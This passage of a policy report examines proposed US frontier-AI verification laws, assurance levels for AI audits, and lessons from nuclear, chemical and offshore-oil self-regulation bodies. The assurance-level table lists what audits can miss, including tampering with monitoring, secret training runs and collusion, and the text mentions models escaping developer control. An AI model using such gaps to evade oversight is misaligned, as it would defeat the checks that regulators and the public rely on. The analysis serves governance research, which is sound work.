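The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By early December there was no sign that either committee had approved the bill, and it will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

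The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections has made Trahan the more important sponsor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan released an outline on 19 November but had not released the full text as of 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

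Illinois already has a law that will require frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

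The Illinois audit resembles the one in the middle tier of the federal bill. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has met the law's safety framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, but does not appear to license them or to require the ongoing judgement of adequacy that the largest developers would face under the FRONTIER Act. The two would also cover different companies. For example, a start-up that had spent $1 billion on AI but earned only $100 million would need an auditor under the federal bill but not in Illinois.

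Illinois lawmakers had to consider whether enough qualified auditors existed. Representative Daniel Didech pointed to small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Amendments still delayed the audit requirement from 2027 to 2028.

The Illinois requirement might never take effect if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among those the bill is meant to override. Trahan's rewritten version would override only state laws that protect the public less than the federal one. Someone would then have to decide whether an audit with a lower spending threshold but a higher revenue threshold protects the public more or less.

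### Competition or a government tester

Andrew Freedman's non-profit, Fathom, supports the FRONTIER Act because AI changes faster than Congress can amend a law. The bill sets a standard for catastrophic risk but names no particular test, and it lets competing verifiers improve their methods. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte similarly argues that regulation must keep pace with AI without holding back American innovation.

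The bill would let a verifier adopt a new test without a vote in Congress or in a federation, but it is less clear whether competition would push it to do so. A developer choosing a verifier may care most about price, speed and the risk of leaks, and may not prefer one that finds more faults. The rule on obsolete methods would probably do more than competition to keep tests current. But the Under Secretary's staff would have to know which methods are obsolete to apply that rule, so the government would still need some of the expertise it was trying to get from the market.

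Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to review AI models itself. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. On 10 November, he and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would assign these reviews to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model before release and could take another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

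The NSA knows far more than a private firm about what foreign hackers can already do, so it can better judge how much a model would help them. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Gottheimer's bill would also delay a release until the review was over. But its reviews would concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and radiological weapons, while a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would also examine how a company makes decisions and whether its models could escape its control. Congress could have the NSA do the classified tests and private verifiers assess the company, though a developer would then have to satisfy two reviewers.

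### The AI Assurance Levels

If verifiers use different methods, outsiders need a way to compare their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. A level shows how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

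| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets and does | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests several versions of one system from outside, with safety filters on and off; reads selected documents; interviews key staff | Dangers that only skilled testers can bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
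| 2: Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Gets partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, and records of how the company uses its computing power; repeats some of the company's own tests; interviews staff across the company | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Gets full access to all models; monitors them continuously; may examine any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
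| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspects hardware and sites, sometimes without notice; uses tamper-evident logs and several independent teams | Entirely new ways to cheat |

Much of the scale concerns what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled while the company's own researchers use a more dangerous model with fewer safeguards. A level-1 audit covers one system and could easily miss this. At level 2, the auditor also confirms that the model being tested is the one customers get.

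Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if investment began soon. METR's placement at Anthropic looks closer to level 2 than level 3, because Anthropic withholds the design of its models. Level 3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't require this.

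The levels would make it harder for a verifier to pass off three weeks of outside testing as a full examination of a company. They would be less useful for comparing two auditors on the same level, because Alder and Birch could both have reported a level-1 result even though one gave its volunteers two days and the other two hours.

### Choosing the mildest verifier

The main objection to the FRONTIER Act is that each developer would choose its own verifier and probably pay it. Very few companies are large enough to need a verifier, so losing a single client could cost one a large part of its income. Fear of such a loss has led inspectors in other industries to soften their findings. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, said that lawmakers there are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal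 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The bill has several defences against this:

- **Entry:** A verifier must prove its independence and get approval for its methods before it can take clients, and every assessment must meet minimum requirements.
- **Reporting:** The government receives each report when the developer does, so the developer cannot bury it.
- **Rechecking:** The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce a verifier's findings.
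- **Publication:** Outsiders can read a redacted report. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks the redactions go too far, the Under Secretary must review them.
- **Revocation:** A verifier whose clients' models fall short of the standard can lose its licence.

Rechecking is probably the most useful of these, because a lenient verifier would know that its work might be checked again. But the bill does not require random assignment, regular rotation or a pooled fund like the one in the model charter. It also does not stop a developer from dropping a verifier after a harsh report. It bans fees that depend on results for annual auditors but not for verifiers. The Under Secretary could probably fill some of these gaps by regulation.

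The bill also protects verifiers from most lawsuits. If a model that a verifier assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the verifier only for death or serious injury, and must show by clear and convincing evidence that it engaged in wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few small organisations would risk assessing a model that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But under this standard, a merely careless verifier faces few consequences except losing its licence.

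The threat of revoking a licence is weak if there are only two or three verifiers. Revoking one could leave some of the largest AI companies without an assessor, because the other verifiers might have no staff to spare. The Under Secretary could revoke a licence more easily if there were ten verifiers, but developers would also have more choice when looking for a lenient one.

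## Can an industry's own safety body discipline its members?

AI developers could form a federation of operators and inspect one another instead of relying on licensed verifiers. The obvious weakness of such a body is that the companies it must discipline also pay for it and sit on its board. Three American industries have tried it, each after a disaster. Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care programme after a leak at Bhopal, in India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Oil companies set up the Center for Offshore Safety after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. INPO has by far the strongest sanctions of the three, and a powerful federal regulator behind it.

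### How INPO inspects a plant

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to police its own standards of excellence, on top of stricter federal rules. The utilities founded INPO two months later. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report on Deepwater Horizon, describes INPO at length as a possible model for oil companies.

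At that time INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and up to two more writing their report and reviewing it with INPO's president. They also watched the operators deal with problems on a simulator. INPO avoided writing its reports as checklists because it did not want plants to settle for ticking boxes.

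The site then received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Each year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for the wider conference, INPO named only the sites with a 1. Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010 that "when the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately".

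A bad grade also makes insurance more expensive. The utilities insure their plants through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which is allowed to see the grades at INPO's office and charges less for sites with good grades. The insurer also requires each utility to belong to INPO or show that it has equivalent oversight, which none had ever tried to do. Membership is legally voluntary, but a utility that resigned would probably lose its insurance. This requirement solves the problem of easy exit, which the model charter leaves to outside parties, and makes INPO a federation in practice, since a member can't refuse an evaluation without consequences.

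INPO also accredits the utilities' training programmes. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a former official of the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, who said the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO.

The public sees almost none of this. INPO gives a site's results only to the chief executives and site managers, and removes the site's name before passing lessons on to other plants. It meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and notifies the agency if it finds serious problems at a particular plant. Secrecy probably makes staff more willing to admit mistakes to a visiting team, but outsiders largely have to trust that INPO is strict. The model charter, by contrast, lets every member publish.

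### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of INPO's power came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The political scientist Joseph Rees examined the case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a largely favourable study of INPO. The title refers to nuclear executives' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin all of them.

INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC. In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive. A year later they rated the plant 5. Its rating improved to 4 in October 1986, after letters, private meetings and extra visits. The NRC was also worried, and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November.

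None of this stopped the misconduct in the control room. Late in 1986 Philadelphia Electric had brought in six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional, and the operators resented them. The engineers tried without success to alert the company's managers, then told the NRC how the operators were behaving. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators slept on duty. People interviewed in the company's investigation also described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

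The Oil Spill Commission gives INPO more credit, writing that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order. Pate's letter is more convincing on this point because he wrote it within a year of the shutdown and had no reason to play down INPO's part. According to Pate, peer pressure failed for more than two years while two reactors kept running, and then whistleblowers and a federal agency closed the plant.

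INPO had far more influence after the shutdown, because Philadelphia Electric now needed the NRC's permission to restart. The company's recovery plan put most of the blame on the operators. A panel of industry advisers that INPO had convened objected that the trouble started at headquarters, and the NRC also rejected the company's version. INPO's next evaluation rated the plant 5 again. When its team presented the findings, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

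In January 1988 Pate wrote to the board that conduct at the plant was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their posts, but apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), and other top executives also lost their jobs.

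INPO could not close the plant or dismiss anyone. Its strongest measure was to give a damning report to people who could, and it seldom did so. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of the chemical industry that uses INPO as a comparison, counts only two times that INPO had chosen to reveal an assessment to the NRC.

### Davis-Besse

INPO found the problem at Peach Bottom but could not get it fixed. At Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors recognised the problem. In March 2002 workers repairing cracked fittings on top of the reactor found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole about the size of an American football in its lid, through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the water, which was at roughly 150 times atmospheric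 pressure.

Photographs from a refuelling stop in April 2000 had already shown rust-coloured deposits on the lid. In late 2001, after similar reactors had developed cracks, NRC staff drafted an order that would have shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the NRC let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced that decision. The plant stayed shut for two years, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million after accepting that prosecutors could prove its employees had misled the NRC about past inspections.

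Davis-Besse looks like a common-cause failure. INPO and the NRC were separate safeguards, but both relied heavily on what the plant's staff had looked for and chose to report. A second inspector adds little if the company gives both inspectors the same inaccurate information.

### How much credit INPO deserves

The industry's record since 1979 is good. Claims Journal reports that American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s. The Oil Spill Commission reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. No American power reactor has melted down since INPO's founding.

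INPO can't take all the credit for this. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, utilities gained experience, and owners had a commercial reason to improve their plants, because a plant that runs more of the time earns more. Researchers also can't compare members with non-members, because every utility with a reactor belongs to INPO. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper on the chemical industry by the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, notes that this problem is common with safety programmes in concentrated industries, where nearly all the firms join at once.

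Utilities that run both nuclear and coal plants allow a rough comparison. Morris said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal plants. Utilities had resisted regulation of coal ash and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the federal government stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear reactors and belonged to INPO, so the same company could be under strict discipline in one business and very little in another. But the NRC also regulated reactors much more strictly than anyone regulated coal ash, so the comparison reflects the combined effect of INPO and the NRC.

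Newcomers may now weaken that combination. Nine companies, many of them start-ups, are taking part in a federal pilot programme for new kinds of reactor. Camacho found that by April 2026 only one, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join that year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. Most would-be builders have never built a reactor, and INPO can look like red tape to a company that has not seen its benefits.

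INPO was in talks with a dozen other companies, and insurers may push the rest to join once they have plants to insure. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to cut its own inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies the cut by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A start-up outside INPO would get the lighter federal inspections without the strict private ones that are supposed to make up for them.

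### Responsible Care

The Bhopal plant belonged to an affiliate of one company, Union Carbide, but polls found that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

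King and Lenox describe how little the association could enforce. One of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. Under the pollution code, they had to keep reducing waste, but each company decided by how much. Companies assessed their own progress every year, the chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member but had not done so.

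To see whether the programme worked anyway, King and Lenox used the federal inventory in which factories report their toxic emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate. Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant in a second test, which removed fixed differences between companies but depended on the few that joined or left. The tests therefore give fairly clear evidence that joining did not speed up a company's progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed progress down. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could point to real improvements that it would probably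 have made without joining.

The industry replied, in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had since modernised the codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

The harder problem for researchers is that companies choose whether to join. If companies with stubborn pollution problems are more likely to join, the programme will look less effective than it is. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this by using factors that made a company more likely to join but did not directly change how much a given plant polluted, such as the situation of the company's other plants. For example, if Dow Chemical were under local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, the whole company would have a reason to join, but that pressure shouldn't by itself change what Dow's plant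 in Louisiana emits. The method would fail if Dow developed cleaner technology for New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, while pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 per cent a year. The size of this effect is uncertain. In an earlier working paper with a smaller sample, they looked at air pollution per employee and found no clear average effect; the plausible range ran from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. They found no evidence of a worthwhile reduction in either version.

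The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, as they explain in a slide presentation on the method, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* To allow for companies' choice to join, they used the share of a company's emissions that federal law already required it to cut. A company with a high share had more reason to join because it could meet much of the pollution code at no extra cost, but the equipment that cleans its exhaust gases would not stop a tank from exploding.

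There are reasons to doubt the 69 per cent. Members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants, at 1.59 against 1.12 per 100 plants a year. Under the model, the members' rate without Responsible Care would have been 4.31, almost four times that of non-members, which is hard to believe. The result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents isn't significant at all. A simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would still be a useful gain, worth about $180 million a year in avoided losses by the economists' estimate.

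| Study | Sample | Finding on members |
|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | About 1,500 firms, 3,606 plants, 1987–96 | Emissions fell no faster than at other firms, and perhaps more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 1,759 firms, 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Pollution 15.9 per cent higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1,867 firms, 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, or 0.66 fewer with matching |

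Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to what each goal costs a company. An explosion destroys the company's own property, raises its insurance costs and exposes it to lawsuits. Managers can reduce the risk by paying more attention, and workers have good reason to help. Cutting emissions often means rebuilding part of the plant, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals, so companies faced no penalty for failing to cut them. A programme of reminders and peer pressure can help companies do what is already in their financial interest, but it seems to do little when the safe choice is expensive.

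The same would probably hold for AI. A developer loses a valuable asset if someone steals its model, so a club without sanctions might improve security a lot. It would probably do less to get developers to delay a profitable release for another month of tests, which is more like rebuilding the plant.

Outside inspection alone may not change this. The American programme made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 member and non-member facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, though, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

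Responsible Care may have worked better as protection for the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to others after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the companies formed Responsible Care. This benefited members but was awkward for safety, because companies that suffer less from each other's accidents have less reason to complain about each other.

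### The Center for Offshore Safety

Eleven workers died when BP's Macondo well blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig in April 2010. The Oil Spill Commission blamed BP and its contractors, but it also criticised the American Petroleum Institute (API), which both lobbied for the industry and wrote its technical standards. Industry representatives told the Commission that API's safety standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. The Interior Department had long copied API standards into federal regulations, so weaknesses in the standards carried over into the regulations.

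For years API had also fought a rule requiring every offshore company to have a complete safety management system. Many of the same companies already worked under such rules in the North Sea. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters.

The Commission wanted the industry to create a self-policing body like INPO, alongside a stronger federal regulator, and to keep API out of that body. Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report* quotes the Commission calling API "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution" and unfit for a self-policing role because of its record of opposing reform.

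API replied that the Commission had cast doubt on an entire industry because of a single incident (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). Nuclear executives had instead concluded after Three Mile Island that the public would judge them all by a single incident, whether or not this was fair.

Two months later API's board approved the Center for Offshore Safety and put it inside API. McIntyre (2011) reported in *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry* that API's standards and certification arm would run it. API stressed that this arm had separate funding and regular outside audits. Bud's Offshore Energy's *API to establish offshore safety center* (2011) reports that API also promised the Center would rely on independent, third-party auditing of companies. The Center's first director had spent 40 years at Shell, according to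 SourceWatch's *Center for offshore safety*. That alone is a weak objection, since INPO also depends on people from the industry. But INPO leaves lobbying to a separate organisation, the Nuclear Energy Institute.

Five years after its creation, the Center still fell well short of what the Commission had asked for. In the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016), an expert committee repeated the call for an independent safety organisation with no advocacy role. It suggested separating the Center from API and requiring every organisation in the offshore industry to join. The membership would be much larger than INPO's, since about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors worked in the Gulf of Mexico. The committee's advice is evidence about the Center's independence, not its effect on accidents. There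 seems to be no study of that effect like those of Responsible Care.

### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

According to King and Lenox's summary, Rees attributes INPO's success to its small membership, regulation that limited competition between members, and the backing of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The fear of shared ruin and the link to insurance were two further conditions. The other two bodies lacked most of these five.

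| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accident can ruin everyone | Yes, and executives believe it | Partly; Bhopal hurt the whole industry's reputation | Partly; API objected to judging the industry by one accident |
| Few members | 26 utilities in 2010 | About 180 companies | Potentially over 1,000 |
| Little competition over the hazard | Yes | No | No |
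| A costly sanction | Higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | Expulsion, not used by 2000 | Nothing comparable to INPO's |
| A regulator behind it | The NRC can close a plant | Regulators existed, but did not enforce the codes | Federal rules on safety systems since 2010 |

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are fairly hopeful that AI companies could do something similar. Their Oxford paper draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and argues that voluntary initiatives can make good use of developers' expertise and resources without burdening them too much. Most of its recommendations are for the Frontier Model Forum and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which has since turned away from safety. But aviation and nuclear power are favourable cases, because both have a strong regulator and customers who are frightened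 by accidents. The chemical and offshore oil industries are less encouraging examples, and AI resembles them in several ways.

AI developers share some of the consequences of an accident. After the Medicare breach, Australian ministers promised rules for every frontier company, not only OpenAI. But customers who lose faith in one AI company can move to a rival within a day, whereas households usually could not switch utilities after a nuclear accident. A developer might therefore gain from a competitor's disaster, provided it was not so bad that governments restricted everyone. There is also less agreement about the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare the two technologies, several of which point out that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to produce a consensus about its risks.

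Frontier developers are few enough to hold a meeting like INPO's, but there may be too few. With 26 utilities, no single executive could do much to soften a grade. In a body of three, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, each company would judge its two main competitors. It could grade one of them harshly to slow it down, or give a lenient grade in return for one. New companies and foreign developers might stay out, as most of the reactor start-ups have so far.

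The condition on competition is probably the hardest to meet. A utility gains nothing from having a more dangerous reactor than its neighbour, but AI companies compete by making models more capable, and customers often want the same abilities that worry evaluators. For example, a model that is very good at finding software flaws is useful to both a network's defenders and its attackers. INPO can send one utility's engineers to another's plant for two weeks, but it is hard to imagine Google letting OpenAI's engineers do the same when Anthropic won't show the design of its models even to the METR staff who work in its offices.

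Developers could still copy the parts of INPO that reveal less, such as circulating incident reports with the company's name removed. Hatz cites a recommendation that developers decide in advance which events they must report, which would make it harder to explain away an embarrassing one afterwards. Inspectors would have to be people who don't work for a rival. This suggests a federation of overseers, with the developers' chief executives meeting once a year to hear the grades.

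For now, a costly sanction would have to come from outside insurance, because AI companies can operate without cover for a catastrophe. Large customers, cloud providers or governments could agree to deal only with developers in good standing. If the Standards Authority's only penalty were expulsion, the Authority would resemble Responsible Care, whose members had little reason to fear expulsion because none had been expelled.

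American AI developers also have no equivalent of the NRC, since the bills that would let officials suspend a dangerous model have not become law. At Peach Bottom, INPO's criticism led to executives losing their jobs only after the NRC had closed the plant. An AI industry safety body could likewise write to a company's board, but the company could keep selling the model.

Governments may also treat an industry body as a reason not to regulate. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. According to the Oil Spill Commission, the agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to prepare for a fall in house prices. When the utilities founded INPO, the NRC already had the power to close plants, and the utilities knew that it might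 do so. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to build the industry body first, and if it looks respectable enough, legislators may decide that they do not need a regulator.

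## Can a central office hold regional bodies to one standard?

INPO deals directly with the companies it inspects, which are all in one country. A federation that covers a continent or the whole world usually works through regional bodies, as the Atlantic Council's proposed network of AI institutes would. Its central office has to check the inspectors as well as the companies. Some regions may be more lenient than others, and outsiders may not learn which ones until something goes wrong.

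Two federations in the energy industry face this problem with very different legal powers. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has four regional centres that review nuclear plants around the world, but no law requires anyone to obey it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has six regional bodies that oversee the companies running the power grid, and an act of Congress lets it fine companies that break its rules.

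### How WANO works

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster convinced nuclear companies on both sides of the Iron Curtain that an accident at one plant would harm them all. They met in Moscow in May 1989 and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which now has more than 125 members operating more than 460 reactors.

WANO is a federation of operators. Its charter commits it to making nuclear plants as safe and reliable as possible, mainly through peer reviews similar to INPO's. It also trains staff, sends experts to plants that want help, and circulates reports on accidents and near misses. According to WANO's *Our mission*, it does not regulate anyone or lobby for the industry. It keeps its reviews confidential. Tom Mitchell, a former chairman, defends this confidentiality in World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*, arguing that operators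 do best when they can speak openly and directly to one another.

The regional centres are in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and each has its own director and governing board. An office in London oversees them, and WANO has been working to turn a support office in Shanghai into a fifth centre. Companies usually join a centre based on their location, but WANO also lets members choose a centre for its expertise or belong to more than one. For example, the chairman of JNPC, a Chinese company that runs Russian-designed reactors, is a governor for the Moscow Centre, while the head of another Chinese company is a governor for Tokyo.

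A main governing board sets policy for the whole association. According to WANO, the board has three governors from each of the four regional centres, plus the chairperson, the president and the chief executive. The chair of each regional board and the chief executive of the region's largest member get seats automatically, and the regional board nominates the third governor. The regions therefore fill 12 of the 15 seats.

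The seat for the largest member goes to someone who can order improvements at many plants at once. It also makes the London office answerable to the companies whose plants most often need reviewing. The governors include the head of Rosenergoatom, which runs all of Russia's nuclear power plants, and a senior executive of EDF, which runs all of France's.

A chart in a WANO presentation shows each regional centre answering to its regional board for the quality of its work, and to the London office for carrying out the main board's policies. Suppose the main board wants every plant reviewed every four years, but companies on one regional board find the visits a nuisance and let the centre fall behind. The London office can object. If the regional board doesn't give way, the dispute presumably goes to the main board, where that regional board's chair has a vote.

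### Fukushima and the late reviews

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami more than twice as high as the Fukushima Daiichi plant could withstand flooded its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. By then WANO had reviewed every nuclear station in the world at least once. That August its managing director, George Felgate, asked a summer school for nuclear professionals in Oxford whether WANO had failed.

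The figures in Felgate's slides, *Post-Fukushima WANO* (2011), suggest that WANO's London office had at least fallen well short of holding its regional bodies to one standard. WANO aimed to review each station every six years, but 21 stations had gone longer than that, some of them 10 to 13 years. It wanted each reactor to send at least one report a year about something that had gone wrong, but about 30 reactors sent none. In 2010, 62 per cent of the most important events were directly related to experience the industry already had. The London office knew about all of these problems but had not managed to fix them.

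More punctual reviews might not have prevented the Fukushima disaster, though. WANO had focused more on preventing accidents than on responding to them, and its reviews did not cover plant design, so a team could have overlooked the height of the sea wall. The industry had had earlier warnings about flooding, including a flood at the Blayais plant in France in 1999 and a tsunami at the Madras plant in India in 2004.

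Six days after the Fukushima tsunami, WANO told all its members to check whether their plants could cope with an earthquake, a flood or a total loss of power, and to report by 13 May. Replies covered every commercial reactor except those at the two Fukushima stations. They revealed 218 gaps involving equipment that a plant would need after an earthquake but that nobody had certified to survive one, and 203 involving emergency procedures that were missing or needed work. A central office without legal powers can evidently get answers from almost all its members within eight weeks when every member is frightened. WANO had found it much harder to keep reviews on schedule in quieter years.

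### What WANO changed

The board set up a commission within three weeks of the accident, and members unanimously accepted its recommendations that October. According to WANO (2015), members must now host a review every four years, with a follow-up after two. In some countries a national body's review can count instead if it meets WANO's criteria, as INPO's may in the United States. Reviewers also look at emergency plans, the handling of severe accidents, the storage of used fuel, and how a plant manages the parts of its design that matter most for safety.

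WANO also started reviewing every member's headquarters, where decisions about money and staff can make a plant less safe. Since September 2014 it has rated the overall nuclear safety risk of each plant it reviews and sent the rating to the company's chief executive. These ratings are similar to INPO's grades, although WANO has no insurer to raise a company's premiums after a bad rating.

The most important change for the regional centres was that WANO began to inspect itself. In 2012 it assessed all four centres and the London office, and in 2014 it returned to check what they had fixed. It planned to repeat the assessments every four years. They measured, among other things, how consistently the offices ran WANO's programmes. The detailed findings do not appear to be public, so an outsider can't tell whether the Moscow Centre reviews plants as strictly as the Atlanta Centre does.

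In February 2010, before Fukushima, members voted for another reform, which put more chief executives on the main board. Felgate explained in World Nuclear News' *Changes for international nuclear safety* that it gave more control to the people with the greatest stake in safety. Eighteen months later, 21 stations were still overdue for a review, so adding chief executives had not been enough to clear the backlog.

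Even a strict schedule depends on plants being honest. Felgate's 2012 version of *Post-Fukushima WANO* describes a loss of power at the South Korean reactor Kori 1 in February 2012, less than a year after Fukushima. During maintenance, a mistake cut off the outside power supply. One emergency generator failed to start and the other was out of service, so the reactor had no AC power for 12 minutes and no cooling for 19. The station manager hid the event from the regulator and the company's headquarters. In a survey that May, only 23 per cent of staff answered positively when asked whether safety was the overriding priority at the plant.

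### The war in Ukraine

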